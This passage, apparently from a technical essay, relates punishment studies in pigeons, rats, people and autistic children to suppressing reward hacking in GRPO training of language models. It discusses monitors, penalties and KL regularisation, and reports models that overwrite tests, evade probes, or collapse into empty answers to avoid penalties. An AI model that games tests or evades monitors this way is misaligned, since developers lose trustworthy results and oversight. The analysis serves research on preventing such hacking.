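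Farley's third experiment kept the shock schedules the same but made food more frequent on both keys, with one key always delivering it twice as often as the other. As food became more frequent, all five pigeons divided their responses more equally between the keys. This fits the subtractive model, because a fixed number of shocks cancels a smaller share of the food when there is more of it. According to Klapes, the competitive model requires the opposite trend. But with the schedules in the order the dissertation lists them, the competitive model's equation gives a constant preference of two to one, which doesn't fit the birds' behaviour either.

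Shocks and grain are hard to compare, so Critchfield, Paletz and colleagues (2003), in *Punishment in human choice*, used money as both reward and punishment. Undergraduates clicked a mouse to gain 8 cents at a time and sometimes lost 8 cents. The first experiment tested whether the losses worked as punishers. Four students could earn equally on two sides. When losses began on the side they preferred, they responded less there and more on the other.

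The next experiment had the same proportions as the worked example. Five students could gain money four times a minute on one side and twice a minute on the other, and lose it once a minute on each. For these rates, the subtractive model gives a preference of 0.75 for the richer side and the competitive model gives 0.63. With the losses doubled, the subtractive model gives 1.00 and the competitive model 0.60. The students' preference increased when losses were introduced and increased further when they doubled, as judged by eye from the plotted data.

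Critchfield and colleagues then made the losses on each side proportional to the gains. Under the subtractive model, this should not change preference, and it didn't for three of the same five students. In two final experiments, the researchers added the generalised law's bias and sensitivity parameters to both models, then fitted the models to the choices of 13 people. The subtractive model explained more of the variation for 11 of them.

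### How far subtraction can be trusted

These tests compared the two punishment models with each other. They didn't show that either was better than a model with no punishment in it.

Riley, Klapes and McDowell (2018) made that comparison in *Toward a contemporary quantitative model of punishment*, using the data from Critchfield and colleagues' final experiments. They used information criteria, which score a model on how closely it fits the data, with a deduction for each adjustable number. The subtractive model scored best, but it led the generalised matching law, which ignores the losses altogether, by only 7.5 points. Researchers in this field usually want a lead of at least 10 before they rule out the weaker model.

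The losses may still have affected preference. Equal punishment changes preference in much the same way as a higher value of a, so the fitted sensitivity can absorb some of the effect. The data sets were also small, and Klapes notes that some participants' published results cover only four of the experiment's seven schedule pairs. A later reanalysis in the dissertation combined data from three pigeons, 21 rats and 13 people, with seven to twelve schedules each. The generalised law again scored better than five newer punishment models once the score allowed for their complexity. All of the models explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the median case, which leaves little for a punishment term to add.

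Subtracting punishers from rewards also requires an exchange rate between them. In de Villiers's second experiment, the leaner key delivered about 22 food rewards and 60 shocks an hour. Simple subtraction would give that key a negative value, which makes no sense as a share of pecks. Farley and Fantino had already proposed multiplying the number of punishers by an adjustable exchange rate, but here the rate would have to be below 0.375 for the equation to work. With animals, the experimenter has to estimate the rate from the same behaviour that the model is supposed to explain, whereas in training the developer sets it, since the penalty and the reward are in the same units.

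The problem remains when money is used, because people may weigh losses more heavily than gains. Klapes cites research on gambles in which a loss had about twice the effect of an equal gain. With losses counted double, the subtractive model would give a preference of 1.00 in the worked example instead of 0.75.

The model that Klapes eventually favoured gives rewards and punishers separate sensitivities, aᵣ and aₚ:

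log(B₁/B₂) = aᵣ log(r₁/r₂) + aₚ (p/r) log[(r₁/r₂)(p₂/p₁)] + log b

Here p and r without subscripts are the totals across both sides. If punishment is equal on the two sides, sensitivity to reward becomes aᵣ + aₚ(p/r), so more punishment strengthens the preference for the richer side. If punishment is proportional to reward, the middle term is zero and preference stays the same. The model therefore reproduces the main results in favour of subtraction without subtracting anything. With both sensitivities at 1 and no bias, it gives 0.72 in the worked example.

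In the dissertation, this model did better than the generalised law and the other punishment models on data from people who worked through many schedules quickly. Klapes and colleagues published a comparison of five models in 2025. Behaviorist Book Club's *A contemporary quantitative model for continuous choice under reinforcing and punishing contingencies*, a research summary for behaviour therapists, reports that the new model fitted the human data far better than the older additive or subtractive forms. But the model can't be used when only one response is punished, because the logarithm of p₂/p₁ is then undefined, so it can't describe a monitor with no false positives, which would penalise only the reward hacking.

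A 2025 experiment with pigeons also complicates the subtractive account. Fontes and colleagues gave the birds two keys with changing food schedules and shocks at equal or unequal rates. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Punishment and dynamic choice*, equal punishment strengthened preference for the key that gave more food, but the effect did not grow in proportion to the shock rate, so the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

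### Punishing one response and leaving the other alone

A monitor mostly punishes one of the two responses, and only some of the time. Two related experiments, one with rats and one with people, used this arrangement with responses that were rewarded equally.

In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, rats could press two levers for the same reward, and one lever sometimes also produced a shock. The rats had no preference before the shocks began. They pressed the punished lever less from the first shock session, and the difference grew over the following days. In the human version, *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, people earned points for two responses, and then one response began to occasionally trigger a warning signal and a loss of points. Most people learned to avoid that response.

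A payoff calculation predicts these shifts. If both responses earn the same reward, as a hack and an honest attempt would at a success rate of 100 per cent, any penalty on one should make the other the better choice. The calculation does not predict that some rats and people would keep making the punished response. Both papers attribute this to a failure to learn which response caused the punishment. In the rats, at least, the animals that persisted were neither indifferent to shocks nor unusually attracted to the reward.

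GRPO avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it penalises the answer that the monitor flagged, although it penalises every line of that answer equally.

Punishment can be much rarer than this and still have an effect. Behaviorist Book Club describes an experiment in which people pressed a button for money and lost a small amount on roughly one press in 34. They pressed less whenever the fines were in force, however well the button paid. This is consistent with the break-even formula, in which even a 3 per cent chance of detection lowers the average payoff. But people had no other paid option, so the fall in pressing doesn't necessarily mean that they had found something better to do.

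Dunham (1971) complained that punishment researchers had usually inferred an alternative response from the absence of the punished one, and argued that they needed to measure it independently. Studies of reward hacking likewise need to measure the alternative behaviour to tell whether it has replaced flagged hacking or whether flagged hacking has only declined.

### Cocaine with and without a sweet alternative

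Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, did measure the alternative response. Pressing a "seeking" lever gave their rats access to a "taking" lever on an interval schedule averaging two minutes, and one press on the taking lever delivered cocaine. Some rats could also poke their noses into a dispenser for sugar water, which became available about once a minute.

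For eight days, half of the cycles ended in a foot shock. Some rats received the shock after seeking and lost access to the taking lever, while others received it after taking, in place of the cocaine. In both cases the rat lost the reward and was shocked, as in a scheme that detects a hack with probability 0.5, then cancels the reward R and subtracts a penalty P.

All groups cut back on cocaine. Shocks for taking cocaine were less effective than shocks for seeking it, but this difference disappeared when sugar water was available. Rats shocked for taking then went from choosing cocaine almost exclusively at the taking stage to responding mostly for sugar. Their nose pokes increased, which shows that another response had replaced some of the punished one. Pelloux and colleagues also cite earlier studies of people and animals in which punishment suppressed a response more when another response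 was available.

In their second experiment, the rats had access to cocaine for either one or six hours a day for about two weeks before the shocks began. When cocaine was the only reward, the rats with longer access cut back less under punishment. When sugar was also available, the two groups' averages no longer differed.

Despite those averages, a minority of rats still made more than 100 seeking responses per session in the last four days. These resistant rats were more common after long access. Sugar helped the rats that were already sensitive to punishment cut back further, but it did not reduce the proportion of resistant rats, which took as much sugar as the others and kept seeking cocaine.

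A payoff calculation explains the average result, because rats with a second source of reward lose less by giving up the punished one. It can't explain why only some rats resisted punishment unless those rats valued cocaine more or were less averse to the shocks, and the experiment did not measure either separately. The rats could also collect both rewards in the same session. In training, a model normally has to choose between solving the problem and hacking in each attempt, though some answers solve the problem and also overwrite the tests.

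### Ratio and interval schedules under punishment

If training resembles a ratio schedule, it matters whether punishment works equally well on ratio and interval schedules. *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats* (Jones, Spencer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two directly, with 120 rats trained to seek cocaine and 55 trained to seek food. For some rats, each press on the seeking lever had a one-in-twenty chance of giving access to the reward, and for the rest, access became available after a random interval averaging 60 seconds.

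Over four days of testing, rats received a brief shock on a random third of trials when they finished seeking. The reward remained available, so the shocks were like a penalty that leaves R in place, with a detection probability of one-third.

Rats seeking cocaine resisted punishment more on the interval schedule than on the ratio schedule. Males on the interval schedule completed fewer trials than males on the ratio schedule before punishment began, but more afterwards. Females on the interval schedule kept up a larger share of their earlier rate across the four days, although on the fourth day alone the difference between the female groups was no longer statistically clear. When the reward was food, the schedule mattered only for females, because males resisted punishment on both schedules.

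The payoffs explain part of this. On an interval schedule, a rat can press much less and still collect most of its rewards, and under punishment the interval rats did cut their presses more than their rewards. Jones and colleagues found that the payoffs could not explain why these rats also kept accepting more shocks. They favour habit as the explanation, since interval schedules tend to produce responding that depends less on the current value of its outcome. Effort may also have contributed, because rats on the ratio schedule made more presses for a similar number of cocaine infusions during training, so each shocked trial had required more work from them.

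This suggests caution in generalising from Pelloux and colleagues' rats to a training run. The rats worked on an interval schedule, which may explain at least some of their persistence.

### When losses and rewards don't simply add up

The break-even formula treats doubling a penalty's size as equivalent to doubling its frequency. This may not hold for people. In a study whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Study Finds Punishment May Guide Behavior More Effectively Than Reward*, participants tended to repeat a choice after a reward and avoid it after a penalty. Larger rewards made repetition more likely, but larger penalties did not make avoidance more likely. More frequent penalties would deter such a learner, but larger ones would not. In de Villiers's pigeons, by contrast, stronger shocks shifted preferences further.

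People may also respond differently to a loss and to a lower rate of pay. The review *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* counts the removal of a reward as a punisher when it depends on a response, a definition that covers both fines and cancelled payments. In 2010 Pietras and colleagues had eight students press a button for money and compared fining them for pressing with simply reducing their earnings. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Human responding on random-interval schedules of response-cost punishment*, the fines reduced pressing more. If only net earnings mattered, equal reductions in income should have had equal effects.

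Ventura (2022), in *Asymmetry of Gains and Losses in Human Decision-Making and Choice*, found that losses had larger effects than gains in nearly all participants, but that people varied widely in how they responded to losses. Punishment disrupted most participants' sensitivity to reward, but increased it in a third of those playing for money and 42 per cent of those playing for food. Sensitivity also increases in the subtractive model when both sides are punished equally.

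Some of these departures have no obvious source in reinforcement learning. A penalty of 3.0 and a missed reward of 3.0 change an answer's score by the same amount, so the scoring itself doesn't weigh losses more heavily than gains. GRPO's normalisation does produce diminishing returns from larger penalties, though for a different reason than in animals and people.

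## How reinforcement learning responds to the payoff gap and the size of the penalty

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO make a behaviour more likely when its reward is above average and less likely when it is below. If one behaviour keeps getting more reward than another, training keeps shifting the model towards it until the model does little else. Whether hacking gets more reward than not hacking therefore matters more in the end than how much more it gets, although the size of the difference affects how fast the model changes and how well other parts of training can limit that change.

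### Why training tends towards all or nothing

Suppose a model produces only hacks and honest attempts. Let h be the share of hacks, and let the payoff gap, G, be the average reward of a hack minus that of an honest attempt. From the break-even calculation,

G = (1 − s)R − cJP

and the replicator equation becomes

dh/dt = h(1 − h)G

In the solution, the odds of hacking, h/(1 − h), are proportional to e^(Gt). If G stays above zero, nearly all answers end up being hacks, and if it stays below zero, their share falls towards zero. Halving G doubles the time this takes but leads to the same result.

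The gap can also widen as hacking becomes more common. A model that mostly hacks gets less practice at solving problems, so s may fall, which raises G. Most of Wong and colleagues' probe-penalty runs ended in hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems on average than the untrained one. When a model learns to solve problems honestly instead, s rises and the gap narrows.

Rad and colleagues derive a version of the equation for GRPO, in which p is the share of incorrect answers:

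dp/dt = −η (J′/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J′ is Youden's index for the scorer, written with a prime to distinguish it from the monitor's J. J′ equals the share of correct answers the scorer rewards minus the share of incorrect answers it rewards.

The squared terms make change slow when either kind of answer is rare. With the same σ, a share of 50 per cent changes about 640 times as fast as a share of 1 per cent. A hack can therefore stay rare for much of a run and then take over quickly. In an earlier version of the coding environment, most runs either ended with no hacking or had hacking rise suddenly to between 40 and 60 per cent of answers.

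### When incorrect answers die out

Everything in the GRPO equation except J′, the scorer's index, is positive, so the sign of J′ determines the direction of training. Incorrect answers disappear when J′ is above zero and become dominant when it is below zero. At exactly zero, the rewards favour neither outcome. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", since a noisy scorer with J′ = 0.5 should need roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one but reach the same result.

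They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They deliberately reversed some of the scorer's verdicts and trained five models for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps, the averages were as follows:

| J′ | Incorrect answers rewarded | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved |
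|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changed at zero, as predicted. A scorer only slightly worse than chance destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the problems. The experiment supports the prediction about final performance less firmly, because the runs were too short to show whether training with the noisy scorers would eventually have matched training with the perfect one.

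The two scorers with J′ = 0.3 also gave different results. The equation can explain the difference early in training through σ. A scorer that rejects most correct answers and all incorrect ones gives few rewards, so σ is small and dividing by it makes each update larger. At the model's starting accuracy, this makes learning more than twice as fast as with a scorer that rewards 70 per cent of incorrect answers. Late in training, the equation predicts faster learning with the second scorer.

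### Why an informative monitor may not be enough

A monitor with J above zero may never eliminate hacking. Rad and colleagues compare correct answers with incorrect ones, but a model that stops hacking gets only the results of honest attempts, many of which fail.

Their index can describe this situation if honest attempts count as the good answers and hacks as the bad ones. Without a monitor, the scorer rewards a share s of honest attempts and every hack, so J′ = s − 1. At a success rate of 20 per cent that is −0.8, much worse than the worst scorer in their experiment. A monitor adds cJP/R, so honest work gains ground only if

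cJP/R − (1 − s) > 0

This is the break-even condition divided by R. With full coverage, the coding probe's J of 0.41 and a penalty equal to the reward, the left-hand side is −0.39, so hacking still grows even though the probe's flags are informative.

J above zero would be enough to favour correct solutions if training could reinforce each of them as easily as it reinforces the hack. A correct solution earns R − cuP on average and a hack earns R − ctP, so the solution earns more whenever J and the penalty are above zero. But the unmonitored coding runs suggest that training reinforces the hack more easily. Correct solutions and hacks earned the same reward in those runs, and correct solutions probably outnumbered hacks by more than a hundred to one at the start. Rad and colleagues find that among equally rewarded types of answer, GRPO favours whichever was most common at the start. Hacks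 nevertheless overtook correct answers in all ten runs, probably because the same trick works on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own solution.

The hardest problems may matter most for the same reason. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant success rate is the model's rate on that problem. In the earlier example with a monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time, honest work earned 0.45 more than hacking when the model's overall success rate was 35 per cent. On a problem the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2 and a hack earns 0.8. Training therefore reinforces hacking on that problem, and the model can then use the same hack on other problems.

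### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training procedures also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang et al., 2025) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the starting one. β sets the strength of this KL regularisation.

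With two options and a starting hack share of h₀, training then tries to maximise

hG − β[h ln(h/h₀) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − h₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h/(1 − h) = [h₀/(1 − h₀)] × e^(G/β)

The odds of hacking equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(G/β), where G is the payoff gap. In the earlier version of the coding environment, the untrained model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers, so the starting odds were about 0.0009. Suppose R = 1, there is no monitor, and honest work succeeds a quarter of the time, so that G = 0.75. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^7.5, or about 1,808. The odds rise to 1.63, so about 62 per cent of answers are hacks.

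The table gives the share of hacks for other gaps and strengths, with the same starting rate.

| Payoff gap (G) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.8% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.97% | 62.0% | 3.7% |
| 1.00 | Over 99.99% | 95.2% | 11.8% |

With KL regularisation, the size of the gap affects the final rate of hacking as well as how fast it changes, so a monitor can reduce hacking even if it fails to reach break-even. At β = 0.1, for example, reducing the gap from 0.75 to 0.50 cuts hacking from 62 to 12 per cent. But as long as the gap is positive, hacking ends up above its starting rate, however strong the regularisation.

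Wong and colleagues used a β of 0.001 and a reward of 3.0 for passing. With that β, according to the formula, a payoff gap of only 0.007 would be enough to make half of all answers hacks. This figure is rough because GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations, but their regularisation was almost certainly too weak to stop the hacking. Researchers who train models against lie detectors have also found that the strength of KL regularisation affects the outcome.

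The formula describes an idealised limit with only two options, a fixed gap and enough training to reach the optimum. It also assumes that the model produces the hack during training, although GRPO cannot reinforce an answer that never appears. With a starting rate of one in a billion, a gap of 0.75 and a β of 0.03, the formula gives about 99 per cent hacking, but a run of 102,400 answers, like those in the coding environment, would almost certainly contain no hacks.

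GRPO may also settle at a different level from the formula's. In Rad and colleagues' equation, rewards have little effect on very rare answers. Their condition for rewards and KL regularisation to balance seems to allow more than one share of incorrect answers when the behaviour starts out very rare, although they conclude that there is exactly one for any β above zero. The condition is that the rise in the log-odds equals k × p(1 − p), where p is the share of incorrect answers and k is the strength of the rewards relative to the regularisation. With a constant k of 100 and a starting rate of 0.09 per cent, there is one stable level near 0.1 per cent and another near 90 per cent, with a tipping point at about 4 per cent. A few lucky hacks early on could then determine which level a run reaches.

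### What normalisation does to a large penalty

A developer who can't improve the monitor may want to raise the penalty until G is clearly negative. But when the penalty is very large, GRPO's normalisation partly offsets it and also shrinks the difference between solving a problem and failing.

In an example group of 16 answers with R = 3, three are honest passes, eight are honest failures, four are hacks that the monitor catches, and one is a hack that it misses. The table shows the resulting advantages. It leaves out the reward for code that compiles because that reward is the same for every answer.

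| Penalty (P) | Honest pass or missed hack | Honest failure | Caught hack | Gap between passing and failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | 2.41 |
| 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 6 | +1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 30 | +0.74 | +0.49 | −1.72 | 0.25 |

With a penalty of half the reward, even a caught hack has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Penalties of 3 and 6 make its advantage negative, so training makes it less likely. Raising the penalty from 6 to 30 discourages caught hacks only slightly more, but it shrinks the gap in advantage between an honest pass and an honest failure from 1.41 to 0.25. Because failures outnumber passes, training at a penalty of 30 reinforces failures more in total than passes, and it mostly teaches the model to avoid being caught. A missed hack has the same advantage as an honest pass at every penalty, since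 both earn 3.

Some versions of GRPO subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the gap in advantage between passing and failing stays at 3 whatever the penalty. But with a penalty of 30, a caught hack has an advantage of −21, and the gap is as small relative to that as it would be with the division.

Cai and colleagues point out that centring and standardising cancel any rescaling of rewards that take only two values, so a reward of 10 for a pass instead of 1 changes nothing. The same is true when a monitor adds more values. Multiplying both R and P by ten leaves every advantage the same, so only their ratio matters.

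Normalisation has a different effect when hacks are still rare. At a starting rate of 0.09 per cent, only about one in four training steps of 256 answers contains a hack. That hack will often be the only one in its group of sixteen, and on a hard problem the other fifteen answers may all fail. If the monitor misses the hack, its advantage is +3.87, the highest possible in a group of that size. If the monitor catches it and P equals R, the hack earns the same as the failures, so every advantage in the group is zero. Training therefore reinforces the hack on average unless the monitor catches it every time.

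If P is even slightly larger than R, a caught hack in this group has an advantage of −3.87. Increasing P further doesn't change this, because the standard deviation grows in proportion. The average advantage of a lone hack is therefore negative whenever the monitor catches more than half of them. The average payoff, by contrast, falls to zero when the monitor catches 91 per cent of hacks at a penalty of 1.1R, or 10 per cent at 10R. These figures assume that the monitor flags no honest failures. The standard penalty in the coding environment was exactly R, which may have helped the first missed hacks to spread.

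### Experiments with weaker and stronger penalties

Wong and colleagues varied the monitor's influence in three ways. They set the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution. They moved the monitor's threshold so that it flagged more or fewer answers. They also compared a fixed penalty for each flagged answer, a proportional penalty that lowers the reward for almost every answer, and screening.

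For the probe with a fixed penalty, the break-even formula gives the following payoff gaps at a success rate of 35 per cent. A positive gap means hacking earns more.

| Probe threshold | Penalty | J | Payoff gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.0 | 0.12 | 1.58 |
| Middle | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.33 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Loose | 3.0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 6.0 | 0.41 | −0.53 |

The results broadly follow this order. Hacking persisted under small penalties and low-recall monitors, where it earned clearly more. Larger penalties and looser thresholds suppressed it more often. The payoff gaps are based on the probe's accuracy before training, so they are probably too low for runs in which the model learned to evade it.

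To compare these settings on one scale, the researchers divided the average size of the penalty by the rest of the reward, using the first 20 steps of each run. Fewer runs ended in hacking or degenerated when this ratio was higher (r = −0.65). The correlation covers probes and judges together, and the judges' ratios varied too little to analyse separately.

This ratio is hard to interpret as a measure of punishment for hacking. Hacking had not yet emerged in the first 20 steps, so nearly all the penalties fell on honest answers. A heavier penalty raises the ratio and also takes more reward away from later hacks, while a looser threshold raises it mainly through false positives. The correlation can't show which of these effects reduced hacking.

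In one run with the loose threshold, the probe flagged about 60 per cent of answers at the start, and every flag was a false positive because the model never hacked during training. By step 400 the flags had almost disappeared. The penalties can't have prevented hacking by making hacks less profitable, since there were no hacks to penalise. The model may never have found the hack, or the pressure to avoid flags may have steered it away from answers that resembled one.

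A lower threshold also helped in a third environment, where the model wrote one-paragraph biographies and could earn more by inventing facts. A fixed penalty based on the Qwen3 235B judge did not reduce hacking. With a lower threshold, a more capable judge and easier biographies, hacking fell by 86 percentage points, back to its level before training. Removing these changes one at a time showed that the lower threshold and the more capable judge were both critical.

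Screening was the weakest of the three forms. Only KL regularisation still applied to the answers that screening dropped. When probes did the screening, hacking emerged through answers that the probe had misjudged from the start, and screening with judges brought no benefit.

The proportional penalty at twice the reward had the strongest influence, and 40 per cent of runs in that setting degenerated. The researchers count such runs as hacking the monitor. Only 12 of all 670 runs degenerated, and two of those used partial credit for each test passed instead of a monitor penalty.

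In the degenerate runs under a monitor, most answers in a group received a negative reward, either because they hacked or because the monitor wrongly flagged them. A few worthless answers received almost no penalty, so they scored better than genuine attempts that failed. In one run this led to a collapse at about step 250, after which the model solved nothing, received no penalty and earned only the reward for code that compiles. Just before the collapse, nearly all the answers the monitor flagged were false positives.

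Normalisation helps explain why such answers spread. At twice the reward, the average proportional penalty started close to 3.0, which is as much as a correct solution earns. Suppose a group contains one correct solution, fourteen honest failures and one answer that attempts nothing, with a penalty of 3.0 for each genuine attempt and 0.18 for the empty answer. The correct solution is left with 0.5, the empty answer with 0.32 and each failure with −2.5. Their advantages are +2.74, +2.55 and −0.38, so training reinforces the empty answer almost as strongly as the correct solution. The model can also give an empty answer to problems it cannot solve.

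## Making the honest alternative pay more

A developer can also close the payoff gap between hacking and honest work by helping honest attempts succeed more often. Dividing the break-even condition by R gives cJP/R > 1 − s, where s is the honest success rate. Each percentage point added to s lowers the required cJP/R by 0.01, without changing the monitor.

If the monitor inspects every episode and the penalty equals the reward, honest work breaks even with hacking when its success rate, s, is 1 − J. That rate is 59 per cent for the coding probe at its middle threshold, 36 per cent for the Qwen3 235B judge and 18 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Raising s from 0.20 to 0.49 helps as much as adding 0.29 to J. It also adds no penalties to honest attempts, whereas a heavier penalty or a looser threshold reduces their reward through false positives.

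Without a monitor, the left-hand side is zero, so a hack that always passes earns more reward on average than honest work unless honest work succeeds 100 per cent of the time. By this reasoning, easier problems can make a mediocre monitor good enough, but a monitor is still needed.

### Rewarding an alternative while the problem behaviour still pays

Clinicians face a similar problem with behaviours like hitting and biting, which often persist because they get the person something, such as a toy, attention or a break from work. In differential reinforcement of alternative behaviour, the clinician rewards an acceptable response that serves the same purpose. One common form, functional communication training, teaches the person to ask for what they want, for example by handing over a picture card. The clinician usually also stops rewarding the problem behaviour, which is called extinction.

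MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall (2024) point out in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction* that extinction isn't always possible or ethical. If a caregiver has to respond to a dangerous behaviour, the behaviour is still rewarded, much as an undetected hack is.

Rewarding both responses equally doesn't seem to work. MacNaul and colleagues cite a 1998 summary of 21 inpatient cases by Hagopian and colleagues. In 11 of them, asking and the problem behaviour had the same consequence. None of the 11 reached the target of a 90 per cent reduction, and problem behaviour rose by 17.4 per cent on average. Comparing the rewards gives no reason to expect a change, because a person who already gets what they want by hitting gains nothing by asking.

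MacNaul and colleagues therefore made asking more rewarding. They worked with four autistic children at home and rewarded every request and every instance of problem behaviour. Each child had two treatments, which differed in whether asking brought a larger, quicker or better reward.

| Child | Problem behaviour | One treatment: asking against problem behaviour | Other treatment: asking against problem behaviour |
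|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto, 4 | Hitting, kicking | Ball for 20 s against 5 s | iPad against ball, 5 s each |
| Dominick, 2 | Pulling clothing | Toy for 35 s against 10 s, both after a 40 s wait | Toy at once against after 40 s, 10 s each |
| Maggie, 2 | Screaming | Bubbles at once against after 15 s | Bubbles against ball, both after 15 s |
| Leo, 10 | Biting | Break at once against after 35 s | Break with iPad against plain break, both after 35 s |

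Both treatments reduced problem behaviour and increased asking in all four children, although the problem behaviour never stopped paying.

Before treatment, the researchers had the children choose between two cards that earned equal time with a reward, 5 seconds for most of them and 10 for Dominick. They then lengthened the time for one card in steps of 5 seconds until the child chose it in all ten trials of a session. By then, that card earned three to six times as much reward time as the other. A child who simply maximised reward would have needed only the first step, but because the time rose session by session, some of the delay may reflect slow learning.

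Other studies had weaker results with a single change. According to MacNaul and colleagues, Athens and Vollmer found in 2010 that problem behaviour generally fell most when they changed the amount, delay and quality of the reward together, and that changing only one was not enough for three participants. In 2019, Briggs and colleagues changed only the quality, and problem behaviour fell in two of four people. The children in the 2024 study may have been easier to treat, because some of their problem behaviour was mild and they had already practised asking and been rewarded for it.

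Delay has no counterpart in GRPO, which scores each answer as a whole, and any difference in quality has to be expressed through the size of the reward. The developer can therefore adjust only the amount, and this is harder than it is for the therapist, who can see whether a child asked or screamed. A scorer that can't distinguish an honest pass from a hack rewards both, so raising R for every pass widens the gap between their expected rewards, (1 − s)R.

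A bonus for passes that the monitor has inspected and not flagged would be more selective, but undetected hacks would earn it too. An inspected hack earns the bonus with probability 1 − t. An inspected honest attempt earns it with probability s(1 − u), if false positives fall equally on successes and failures. The bonus helps honest work only when

s(1 − u) > 1 − t

The Qwen3 235B judge misses 33 per cent of hacks and wrongly flags about 4 per cent of honest attempts. Hacks would therefore earn the bonus 33 per cent of the time. If honest attempts succeeded 20 per cent of the time, they would earn it 19 per cent of the time, so the bonus would favour hacking. If they succeeded 49 per cent of the time, they would earn it 47 per cent of the time, and the bonus would favour honest attempts.

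Effort also affects the comparison. *The Impact of Teaching Multiple Responses on Resurgence of Target Behavior* (Loder-Lafferty, Zangrillo and colleagues, 2025) lists changing how much effort a response takes among the ways to keep people using the acceptable one. The requests in the home study were easy to make, such as handing over a card or saying "My turn please".

A language model doesn't tire, but training can still discourage effort by penalising long answers. If length penalties reduce the reward for an honest attempt by k more than for a hack, on average, the break-even condition becomes cJP > (1 − s)R + k. Honest attempts could easily incur the larger penalty when a real solution needs many more lines than an exploit. Wong and colleagues note that some earlier experiments relied on length penalties to prime models to hack.

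### Missed hacks and unpaid honest work

People rarely deliver a treatment exactly as planned. In *Parametric evaluation of procedural fidelity level with combined errors during differential reinforcement*, O'Neill, Rey and colleagues (2026) sort the mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is doing something the plan does not prescribe, such as rewarding the problem behaviour. An omission error is failing to do something it does prescribe, such as rewarding good behaviour. In training, rewarding an undetected hack resembles a commission error, and giving an honest attempt no reward resembles an omission error.

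If a treatment runs at 60 per cent fidelity with both kinds of error, it rewards the alternative 60 per cent of the time and the problem behaviour 40 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent fidelity, it rewards both equally often.

St. Peter Pipkin, Vollmer and Sloman tested this in 2010 with undergraduates who clicked two on-screen buttons, one representing the problem behaviour and the other the alternative. According to O'Neill and colleagues, when both kinds of error occurred, the treatment worked at 60 per cent fidelity and above, but at 40 and 20 per cent the students mostly clicked the problem button. When only omission errors occurred, they rarely clicked it at any level. Both results fit the idea that the students compared the average reward from each button, because the problem button was never rewarded when there were only omission errors.

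When the only errors were commission errors, the students mostly clicked the problem button at 40 and 20 per cent fidelity. Yet even at 20 per cent, the alternative was the better choice, because it should have been rewarded on every click and the problem button on only about 80 per cent. As with the children and the cards, a higher average reward for the alternative was not always enough to make people choose it.

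A similar comparison applies to training when a flag cancels the reward without further penalty. Hacks and honest attempts are then rewarded exactly as often as they would earn the bonus for unflagged passes. With the Qwen3 235B judge inspecting everything, raising the success rate of honest attempts from 20 to 49 per cent would make honest work the better choice.

O'Neill and colleagues tested a different treatment, which rewards the absence of a behaviour. Eleven adults saw a single button, and at first clicking it earned a point about every four seconds. The rule then changed without warning, and they earned a point for every two seconds without a click. In the phases with errors, some clicks still earned points and some pauses earned nothing. The researchers counted the treatment as effective in a session if clicking fell by at least 80 per cent.

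| Fidelity | Chance that a click pays | Chance that a pause pays | Effective sessions | Median change in clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 14 of 22 | −93.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 17 of 22 | −91.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 13 of 21 | −94.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 7 of 20 | −54.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 2 of 22 | −5.5% |

The error-free phase always came first, which may explain why it had fewer effective sessions than the 80 per cent phase. One person kept clicking for three of the error-free phase's three and a half minutes before stopping.

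The treatment seems to break down between 60 and 40 per cent fidelity, as it did with two buttons, but the payoffs here also depend on speed. At 60 per cent, someone who never clicked would have earned about 18 points a minute, and someone who clicked once a second about 24, yet most participants stopped clicking. An earlier experiment by Hronek and Kestner suggests a reason. People whose treatment began error-free and worsened gradually coped better with later errors than people who began at 60 per cent fidelity. O'Neill and colleagues also began each session with an error-free phase.

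This treatment is a poor model for training because its closest equivalent would be to reward every answer that the monitor does not flag. A model could then earn the full reward without attempting the task. Rewarding a specific alternative avoids this because the model has to pass the tests as well as avoid a flag.

### When the alternative stops paying

A behaviour that has nearly disappeared can return when its replacement is no longer rewarded, which psychologists call resurgence. Loder-Lafferty and colleagues note that omission errors can cause resurgence, for example when a caregiver runs out of the reward or fails to give it.

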